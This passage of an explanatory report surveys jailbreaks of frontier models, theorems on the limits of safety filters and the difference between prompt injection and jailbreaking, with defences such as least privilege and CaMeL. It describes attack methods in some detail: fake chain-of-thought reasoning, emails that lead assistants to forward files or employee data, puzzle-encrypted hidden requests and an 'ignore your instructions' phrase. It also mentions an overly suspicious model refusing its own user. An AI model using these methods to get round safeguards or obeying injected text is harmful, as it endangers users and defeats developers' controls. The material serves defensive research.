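The 0.05% refusal rate and the 1,736 hours of attacks concern weapons capable of mass casualties. A classifier trained on those subjects offers no protection on other subjects. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, for instance, don't cover fraud and scams, including social engineering that involves no malicious software. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful.

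Each new subject a classifier covers needs its own rules and brings its own false positives. False positives are easiest to keep low on subjects few people have a legitimate reason to ask about, which may be why classifiers get their best results on weapons and not on everyday programming.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has the longest public record of breaking these systems. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so attackers can evidently avoid most of the loss of model ability that crude disguises cause.

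The best evidence of progress comes from the same report, in which AISI compared how hard it was to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in about 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. AISI attributes gains like this to added layers of defence, including Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and to companies finding and fixing jailbreaks faster.

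Seven hours is still only a working day for a specialist, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The gain was also limited to certain companies and subjects. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests outside biological misuse, and on some systems AISI's testers got answers to certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Better models don't close these gaps by themselves. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, credits gains in safety to investment in engineering, not to more intelligent models. AISI found in data from a public contest that a model's score on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitor is weaker, because the attacker and the model can converse in a language or code that the monitor can't interpret.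 Theoretical results on the limits of filters rely on a similar gap between the model and its filter.

AISI argues that safeguards are useful because making the most capable systems hard to misuse gives defenders time to prepare before cheaper, less protected systems become as capable. This argument depends on filters continually getting harder to break, though they don't have to be perfect.

Tests since then suggest attackers are keeping up. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and CAISI found universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the design in response. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search described earlier, as a way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported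 that Davies's team had got hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

Results on Fable 5 itself follow the same pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed disguises hardly ever worked, and most successful attacks adjusted to the model's replies. FAR.AI's July test, which Fable 5 withstood, had used only fixed attacks.

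Also in July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have a universal technique but withheld it. This protects the public if the technique works, but others can't check how many subjects it covers, how detailed the answers are, or whether later updates have blocked it.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards on either that model or Fable 5. This claim is narrower than saying no universal jailbreak exists. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, which adds up scores for how much a technique helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easily others could obtain it. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero on the last measure, so secrecy alone can lower its rating.

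## The argument that technical defences cannot be enough

Companies that build technical safeguards don't promise to stop every jailbreak. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5, it wrote that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) cites a similar finding by NIST about AI systems in general. A stronger claim is that technical safeguards are inherently insufficient, however well engineers build them.

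1. Safety training leaves the harmful ability in the model.
2. The text of a request doesn't reveal what the person intends to do with the answer.
3. Any rule that decides from the text will therefore let some harmful requests through, block some harmless ones, or both.
4. Attackers can retry, and can adapt to whatever stopped them.
5. So technical safeguards raise the cost of misuse but don't end it.

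Several teams have proved theorems that bear on these premises, under assumptions that real systems meet only in part.

### Prompting out what training left in

The first premise holds for ordinary safety fine-tuning. Models answered harmful requests once researchers had removed the refusal direction, so the ability was still there. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out what an attacker could do with such a remnant. They treat the model's probabilities over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

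P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

Here α is the weight of the bad part, P₋, before anyone writes a prompt. Training can make α tiny, but a prompt s changes the balance. The odds of the bad part against the good part become

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s),

so text that the bad part would be much more likely to write shifts the model towards it. Wolf's team assume that each sentence of such text raises the logarithm of these odds by at least β on average. If they score behaviour from −1 to 1, a prompt of

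(1/β) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

sentences is then enough to make the model behave about as badly as its bad part, to within ε.

Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. An attacker then needs a prompt of only five sentences. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs two more sentences. Adding a protective system prompt lengthens the required attack only in proportion to the length of the system prompt. Choosing the best-behaved of several answers helps even less, because the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers.

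Wolf and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 chat model, using a second copy trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the bad part. About three sentences from the copy were enough to make the chat model disagreeable too. They also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in its base model. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

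According to the paper's summary, an attacker can prompt out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. But the proof also requires the model to contain a bad part that stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the text gets. A model can give every possible sentence some tiny probability without containing such a part. The many-shot experiments described earlier showed a power law, which is slower than the theorem's exponential shift, so each extra example may have less effect as a prompt grows.

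The theorem also measures only the model's next sentence. Writing pages of correct instructions takes special knowledge that writing one rude sentence does not. The theorem covers only a model working alone, with no filter to block its answers and no limit on who can use it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer could avoid the first premise by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, leaving out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged any document containing at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list. The strictest version dropped everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took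 less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

On one test of hazardous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtering withstood this, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

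This is a real exception to the first premise, because a jailbreak can't unblock knowledge that a model doesn't have. But when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Circuit breakers prevented that, but no combination of defences survived an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien's team think good training material would be harder to get, because the hazardous-biology dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

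Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive without any specific knowledge.

Skills that honest users want are even harder to leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of coding, which is valuable to customers but also useful for cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is fairly optimistic that developers can limit dual-use knowledge, including knowledge of cyberattacks, through training data, but warns that the experiments are expensive and prone to error. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as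 an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skills, because they are so closely tied to defensive ones. No experiment discussed here has produced a model that is expert at repairing software but can't attack it.

A developer might instead make two models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, but that doing so would be expensive for an attacker. The developer could give the public the filtered version and professionals the full one, but it would have to decide who counts as a professional.

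### Judging text by its meaning

The second premise matters less for requests that a developer would refuse from anyone, such as one for complete instructions for making a nerve agent, because the user's intent is decisive only for dual-use requests.

Even a rule that applies to everyone requires a way to recognise forbidden content. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter that judges text by meaning can do this perfectly. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general method can decide from a program's text whether the program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

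No filter can always tell whether a program will print the ending of a detective novel. If one could, someone could use it to find out whether any program ever stops, by writing a second program that runs the first and prints the ending only if the first stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

Glukhov's team acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and give answers of limited length. Their second argument does cover short answers. If the model can encode its answers as instructed, and the user may have a key that the filter lacks, any harmless sentence could be a forbidden one in code. A remark about a lighthouse could be code for the murderer's name, as in the earlier example, and so could a remark about the weather under a different code. A filter that had to block every possible coded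 answer would therefore have to block every answer.

This proof assumes that the filter checks only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it fails if the filter also reads the prompt, where the user explains the code. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both, so the proof doesn't apply to it, though it isn't guaranteed to spot every code. The user can still gather harmless pieces in separate conversations, but needs to know how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat the problem as one of computer security, and use access controls and user monitoring as well as machine learning.

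In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state that if a model can produce any finite string, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the rules forbid it. Otherwise, every filter misjudges infinitely many strings.

A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them rarely. Suppose a finite set of strings makes up 99.99% of what the model writes. In principle, a filter could list the permitted strings in that set, pass those and block everything else. It would never release a forbidden answer, and it would wrongly block a harmless one less than 0.01% of the time. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists for any error rate above zero, although they give no practical way to build it. Their theorem therefore supports the third premise only in its weakest form, that filters must make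 some mistakes. It does not rule out a false-positive rate as low as the 0.05% that Anthropic has measured.

Average error rates can still mislead, because attackers look for the mistakes. Amer's team identify an exception, which is that software able to observe and stop every action a program takes can enforce a ban on a specific action exactly, leaving attackers no mistakes to exploit. It doesn't have to predict from the code whether a program will delete a file, because it can block the deletion. This helps with agents, but a monitor can't intercept what a person does after reading an answer.

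In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem about defences that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Such a defence can't simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every result safe. For example, if prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and only those below 0.5 count as safe, the defence must leave 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Because its rewrites can't jump between similar prompts, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't safe. But that prompt is only just unsafe, and proving that larger failures occur requires further assumptions. The theorem also doesn't apply to a classifier that refuses everything from 0.5 upwards, because the classifier jumps from passing prompts to blocking them.

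### Filters weaker than the model

Companies usually make filters smaller and cheaper than the models they guard. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that an attacker can in principle exploit this gap. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little work to create but a long and fairly predictable time to solve.

Their puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. Cryptographers believe that someone who knows only n must do the squarings one after another. Whoever made n by multiplying two primes can take a shortcut. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. The shortcut is to divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then compute r⁴ = 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover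 them from n.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices of wording, and the attacker replaces those choices with the puzzle and the encrypted request, so the result looks like any other prompt. The model extracts the hidden data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time than the model can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

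The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one. Ball's team designed their model to unpack hidden requests, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue, however, that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before, as in 2016, when a thief exploited one in Ethereum smart contracts to take more than $60 million.

This result also covers only filters on prompts. Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is easy whenever harm is easy to recognise. Their separate theorem about answers concerns harm that no efficient filter can detect. Their example of harm that is difficult to judge is a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs an answer they can understand, which makes the harm easier for a filter to recognise.

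Ball's team conclude that filters without access to a model's internal workings can't make it safe. This supports using a different technical defence, such as the probes Anthropic runs on a model's activations, rather than abandoning technical defences. Wolf's theorem applies to models that have no filter. Neither result covers a system that combines safety training, filters and probes.

### When an attack is too expensive to be worthwhile

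The fourth premise has strong experimental support, since adaptive attacks broke all 12 of the published defences that Nasr's team tested. But attackers can't always retry freely, because a company can also adapt by closing accounts and patching weaknesses.

A more basic objection is that even if all four premises and the conclusion are true, the conclusion is not a criticism, because security measures rarely make an attack impossible. Anthropic says its classifiers aim to make jailbreaks very difficult, which may be enough if attackers give up or turn to something less harmful.

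Suppose it costs F to find a jailbreak and c to use it on each task. If it works on n tasks, and each gives the attacker a benefit G beyond what existing tools offer, the attack is worthwhile when

n · G > F + n · c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that F is $20,000, c is $50 and G is $1,000. The attacker then needs 22 tasks to make a profit. A narrow jailbreak wouldn't be profitable, but a universal one might be. If someone publishes the technique, F falls to almost nothing and a single task is enough.

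The calculation applies better to fraud and extortion than to terrorism. A group planning mass murder may not care what a jailbreak costs, and one success could be catastrophic. Attackers can also switch models, so making one company's model expensive to jailbreak achieves little if another offers the same help for less.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks by the danger they create. Anthropic had been developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four axes correspond roughly to the terms in the inequality.

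| Axis | What assessors ask | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | G |
| Breadth | On how many different targets or tasks does it work? | n |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | c |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | F |

The axis scores add up to a level: none (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if developers have no fix in prospect or if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

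Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software that many companies used. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would get a serious rating. A jailbreak that led a model to find it today would be rated CJS-0, even though the model's output would be essentially the same, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it.

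This is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, and it would have given Anthropic and the government a common vocabulary in the dispute over Fable 5. But a jailbreak's score can fall without any improvement in safeguards, because a competitor has released an equally capable model that has none, which leaves the public less safe.

The result also depends on which tasks assessors try. A technique tested only on easy flaws, like those in Amazon's report, could score zero for capability gain, and the scoring would stop there.

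### What "purely technical" has to mean

If "technical" means "built in software", the claim that purely technical defences fail is almost impossible to test. Software also checks passports, limits spending and suspends accounts, so any defence that worked would count against the claim.

A more useful distinction is what information a defence relies on. A purely technical defence uses only training data, prompts, answers and the model's internal state. Other defences also use evidence from outside the conversation, such as who the user is, who has authorised the work and what else the account has done. Refusal training, classifiers and probes are purely technical by this definition, but checking with an employer that a user is a security tester is not, even if a program sends the enquiry.

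Purely technical defences cannot be enough for dual-use requests, because they can't distinguish an attacker from a professional who sends identical text, and so can't stop one while helping the other. Anthropic applies this reasoning to high-risk security work, which it expects Fable 5 to block until the company can better limit access to people it can trust.

The argument is much weaker for requests that a company would refuse to everyone. A purely technical defence may never be perfect, but it could still make misuse rare or difficult enough to be acceptable. No theorem discussed here rules that out, so whether a defence succeeds depends on its measured error rates and how much effort attacks take.

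A single system can use both kinds of defence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use biology out of a hosted model's training data, then connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted users. The filtering would be purely technical, but access to the database would depend on who the user is.

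## Prompt injection and jailbreaking need different defences

Knowing who the users are doesn't protect them from text written by other people. An assistant that reads email or web pages takes in text from strangers, who may have put instructions in that text. In prompt injection, the model receives untrusted text along with trusted instructions and follows the untrusted text as if it were an instruction too. The user may be honest, and is often the victim.

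### A name borrowed from databases

Simon Willison, the programmer who criticised the target of Anthropic's classifier contest, named prompt injection in September 2022. Willison (2025) recalls in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that others had already found the attack. The name comes from SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. A bookshop's website, for example, might build a command by joining the words "find the customer called" to whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a further command instead of a name may get the database to run it.

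Willison's example for language models is a translation app. The developer writes "Translate the following into French", and the app adds the user's text. If the user instead types an instruction to write a poem like a pirate, the model may well follow it.

In March 2024 Willison restated the difference in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, because many people took "prompt injection" to mean putting any bad prompt into a chatbot. An attack is prompt injection only if it targets an application by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model.

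Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text separate, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A model predicts the next token from a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. The NCSC therefore warns that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely.

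The weakness can cause trouble even without an attacker. In 2024 a developer built a chatbot to answer questions from the documentation of one of Willison's programs. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The software had searched the documentation for relevant text and found an example prompt telling a model to pretend to be a gerbil, and the chatbot followed that prompt.

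### One assistant, two attackers

Suppose the publisher of the detective novel gives its staff an email assistant that can search the company's messages and files and send email. The publisher has trained the assistant to reveal the novel's ending only to editors.

A publicist who wants to know the ending claims to be an editor, and the assistant names the murderer. This is a jailbreak because the publicist wrote the request and got an answer that the publisher's rule forbids.

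The next day, an editor asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the last chapter to an outside address, and the assistant does so. This is prompt injection. The editor did nothing improper and could legitimately have asked the assistant to forward the chapter. The assistant's mistake was following an instruction from someone who had no right to give it.

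| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user (the publicist) | Someone whose text the assistant reads (the stranger) |
| Victim | The publisher, or other people whom the answer could harm | The user, and anyone whose data or accounts the assistant can reach |
| Rule broken | What the assistant may do for this user | Whose instructions the assistant may follow |
| If the user gave the order | The user did, and the rule still forbids it | Usually acceptable |
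| Main remedy | Safety training, classifiers and checks on users | Limits on what untrusted text can cause |

In 2024 Willison considered prompt injection far more serious than jailbreaking, because the most common harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 has weakened that comparison. But the harm from an injection still depends, as Willison argued, on what the application can do. An injection that makes a translation app talk like a pirate hurts nobody, while the same weakness in an email assistant can expose a company's files.

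### Cases on the boundary

A user who types "ignore your instructions" may be attempting prompt injection, a jailbreak or both. In the translation app, the developer's prompt is trusted and the user's text isn't, so the pirate poem results from prompt injection by Willison's definition, even though no third party took part. It isn't a jailbreak, because no safeguard was meant to prevent pirate poems. If the developer had put a safety rule in the system prompt and the same words had got past it, the attack would have been both. Willison acknowledges this overlap, since many chat products put some of their restrictions in system prompts. The remedy depends on what the user gains. The developer needs better safeguards if the user gets forbidden content, whereas getting other customers' records means the app has too much access.

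An attacker can also get the user to deliver the hostile text. Willison's posts tagged “prompt-injection” describe Imprompter, an attack that researchers published in October 2024. It disguises a malicious prompt as gibberish, which a user might copy from a website that offers useful prompts. Once the user pastes it in, the chatbot can leak personal details from the conversation. The text arrives as the user's own message, so a defence that trusts everything the user sends will fail. But the user is still the victim, and restricting what the chatbot can send out helps. Mistral, which makes one of the affected chatbots, closed the leak by restricting how the chatbot displayed images.

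Injected text may also use persuasion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, claimed that the recipient's assistant was fully authorised to process employee details, and asked the assistant to submit them to a supposed compliance system. In tests, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. A false claim of authority is a standard social engineering tactic, but the attack is still prompt injection because the user never asked the assistant to send those details anywhere.

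Stopping some attacks requires both kinds of defence. An agent working for an honest user might read a web page containing a jailbreak that makes it do something its safety training forbids. Jailbreaking methods can also defeat injection defences. Willison notes that optimised suffixes can get past filters that use AI to detect injected instructions.

### Why security catalogues group them together

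OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, and counts jailbreaking as part of it. OWASP (2023) described direct prompt injection as "jailbreaking" the system prompt, and indirect injection as manipulating the model through outside content. *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, a Japanese translation of OWASP's 2025 entry, describes jailbreaking as prompt injection that makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

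MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, only partly groups prompt injection and jailbreaking together. Its *LLM Prompt Injection* entry covers malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, and the *Direct* subtype includes users who misuse a model to generate harmful content. But *LLM Jailbreak* is a separate entry, which also covers attackers who alter the model's weights.

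Both organisations define prompt injection by its effect on the model, as input that changes its behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend. This definition suits a security team that must list every way into a system, because prompt injections and jailbreaks both usually arrive as text and one can lead to the other. In MITRE's scheme, an attacker might use prompt injection to gain a foothold, then a jailbreak to make the model use tools it would otherwise withhold.

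The broad category is less helpful for choosing a defence, and OWASP's own advice separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. Its 2025 entry says developers build safeguards into system prompts and input handling to reduce prompt injection, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. Willison warns that a product sold as protection against prompt injection may have been trained only on jailbreaks. It might then block a sentimental story that asks for a dangerous recipe, but let through an email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Some specialists now accept Willison's distinction. A page on the teaching site Learn Prompting describes how its writer changed position after a public discussion that included Willison.

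### How models judge who is speaking

Experiments on language models give a better reason to connect the two attacks. Developers divide a model's input into roles by placing special markers around each piece of text. System text contains the developer's instructions, user text comes from the person chatting, and tool text covers web pages, emails and other material that software fetches. The model's answers and chain of thought also have their own roles. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text, and tool text is treated as information rather than instructions.

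GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was the first OpenAI model to use this method. Willison recorded that a user made it abandon a system prompt about translation within about a day of its release. A few days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger concluded that system instructions were still not a security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify a speaker mainly by style, not by the markers. To test this, the team took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped identical copies in the markers for five roles, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's activations. The passages were the same for every role, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token t with activations h_t, the team define

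CoTness(t) = P( chain of thought | h_t ),

which estimates how strongly the model represents the token as its own reasoning. Similar scores measure how far it represents a token as coming from the user or from a tool.

In a conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as chain-of-thought text (its "CoTness") when it had the correct markers. The score was 83% when the team removed all the markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as user text. Across four open models, text written in a user's style scored between 76% and 88% as user text, even inside the markers for tool output.

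The team then tested whether attackers could exploit this confusion. For each of 313 harmful requests, another model wrote fake reasoning that justified answering and imitated the target model's usual style. The team sent the request and the fake reasoning in a single user message. The six targets, all OpenAI models, had complied at most 4% of the time with plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, three of them complied more than 80% of the time, and the other three, all GPT-5 models, complied between 17% and 52% of the time. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the attack doesn't seem to have relied on a convincing argument.

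Restyling the text had a much larger effect. Removing the features typical of the target's reasoning while keeping the argument the same cut average attack success from 61% to 10%.

Prompt injection showed a similar pattern. An agent summarised web pages containing an order to send out a private file. The team kept the order the same but introduced it in 212 different ways, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded more often as the order registered more strongly as user text, from 2% at the weakest level to 70% at the strongest.

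These results are good evidence that style matters, but they don't show that models can't learn to tell who is speaking. Ordinary injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models tested as agents. Ye and colleagues think the models had memorised common attacks, which would explain why new ones keep working. However, the team measured internal roles only in open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. OpenAI has since trained newer models against GPT-Red, which also learned to plant fake reasoning.

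If this account is right, fake reasoning works for the same reason whether a user types it or an attacker hides it in a web page. For such attacks, jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in who is attacking whom, not in what happens inside the model. But many jailbreaks don't imitate another role. An encoded request or a publicist's cover story, for example, can work even if the model correctly identifies the speaker. Ye's team also treats jailbreaking as the broader category.

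Suppose engineers built a model that always recognised who had written each piece of text. The stranger's order to forward the chapter would fail, because the model would treat it as part of an email. The publicist's request does come from the user, so the model would still have to decide whether to grant it.

### Why refusal training misses a harmless order

Refusal training teaches a model to judge a request by its content. But forwarding a chapter is acceptable if the editor asks for it and wrong if the stranger does. As with dual-use requests, a safeguard that judges only content can't tell the two requests apart, so if it stopped 90% of the stranger's orders, it would also stop 90% of the editor's identical ones.

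Ye and colleagues describe a related drawback of teaching models to be suspicious. A model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse its own user, which shifts control from the user to the model's judgement.

Unlike in dual-use cases, the missing information is available. The email assistant's software can record which text came from an email because it fetched the email. The model may not distinguish that text from the rest once the software joins everything into one prompt, but ordinary code outside the model can keep the record and act on it.

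Training still helps against instructions that would look suspicious from anyone. OpenAI reports that attackers most often try to get ChatGPT to send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most such attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. Willison objects that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers keep looking for the remaining 1%. Most of the defences that Nasr's team broke with adaptive attacks were designed to stop prompt injection.

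### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Since some attacks will succeed, developers can limit the damage in advance. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to constrain them with ordinary software whose rules don't depend on the model's judgement. The NCSC suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for the task if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

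OpenAI gives similar advice but starts from a comparison with people. *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model. In December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection, like web scams, would probably never be completely solved (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's 2026 post compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits how much the worker can refund and flags suspicious emails.

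The technology news site The Decoder calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It does obscure one cause of prompt injection, which is that a model may process a stranger's email as though its user had written it. An employee who believes such an email usually still knows that a stranger sent it. But the comparison is useful for designing defences, because a cap on the refunds an employee or model can issue limits the loss however the deception worked.

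The general principle, least privilege, is to give each part of a system only the access it needs. David C recommends a simple version from an online discussion involving Willison, in which a model processing someone's text should have its privileges reduced to that person's. The publisher's assistant would then have no more access to the last chapter while reading the stranger's email than the stranger has.

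Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with an assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. Its researchers posted a public request to give a project's author more recognition. The assistant read the author's public and private projects and published descriptions of them, including one about a planned move to South America. Removing any one of the three conditions would have prevented the leak.

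Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, also covers harmful actions. Under the rule, an agent may have any two of three properties in a session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent with all three needs supervision, such as a person's approval. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent exposed to untrusted input and able to change things could do harm even without access to private data. Meta then changed its label for the permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

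### Separating planning from reading

An email assistant needs all three properties to be useful, so *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models rather than removing one of the properties. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. It stores its results under labels, so the privileged model can have the software display "email summary 1" without reading the summary.

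Suppose the editor asks the assistant to send a colleague a chapter, using the address in some meeting notes. A stranger who has tampered with the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads them. But the stranger can replace the colleague's address, and the quarantined model will pass on the false one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains this by distinguishing control flow (which actions run, and in what order) from data flow (the values that go into them). Willison's design protects only the control flow.

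*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which adds protection for the data flow. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

1. The privileged model converts the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program, calling tools to fetch emails or files.
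3. If a step needs information from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before an action, the interpreter checks the tags against security rules, and can allow the action, block it or ask the user.

Tags carry over to anything derived from a tagged value. If the program computes y from x₁ to xₙ, then

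sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ),

where ∪ combines the lists of sources. The false address therefore keeps the tag of the notes it came from. If the rule says that the assistant may send chapters only to addresses the editor trusts, the interpreter stops and asks. The stranger can't talk it out of this, because the interpreter checks the value's origin and not the wording around it.

The paper reports that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to prompt injection while they carry out tasks, and provides strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. Willison had not seen a credible defence offer such guarantees. The guarantees come from the software around the models, so neither model has to recognise an attack.

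The guarantees are only as good as the security rules, which users have to write and maintain. If a rule trusts every address in the company, a tampered note could still cause the chapter to go to the wrong colleague. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove where information will flow, and recommends a language built for the purpose.

Frequent requests for confirmation also tire people, who may start to approve everything. Tracking the origin of data can reduce this burden, because only actions that fail the system's rules need confirmation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo and found that it cut requests for human approval by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, with the same share of tasks completed. A user who would otherwise face 30 requests would still face 12 to 20, which is enough to encourage careless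 approval.

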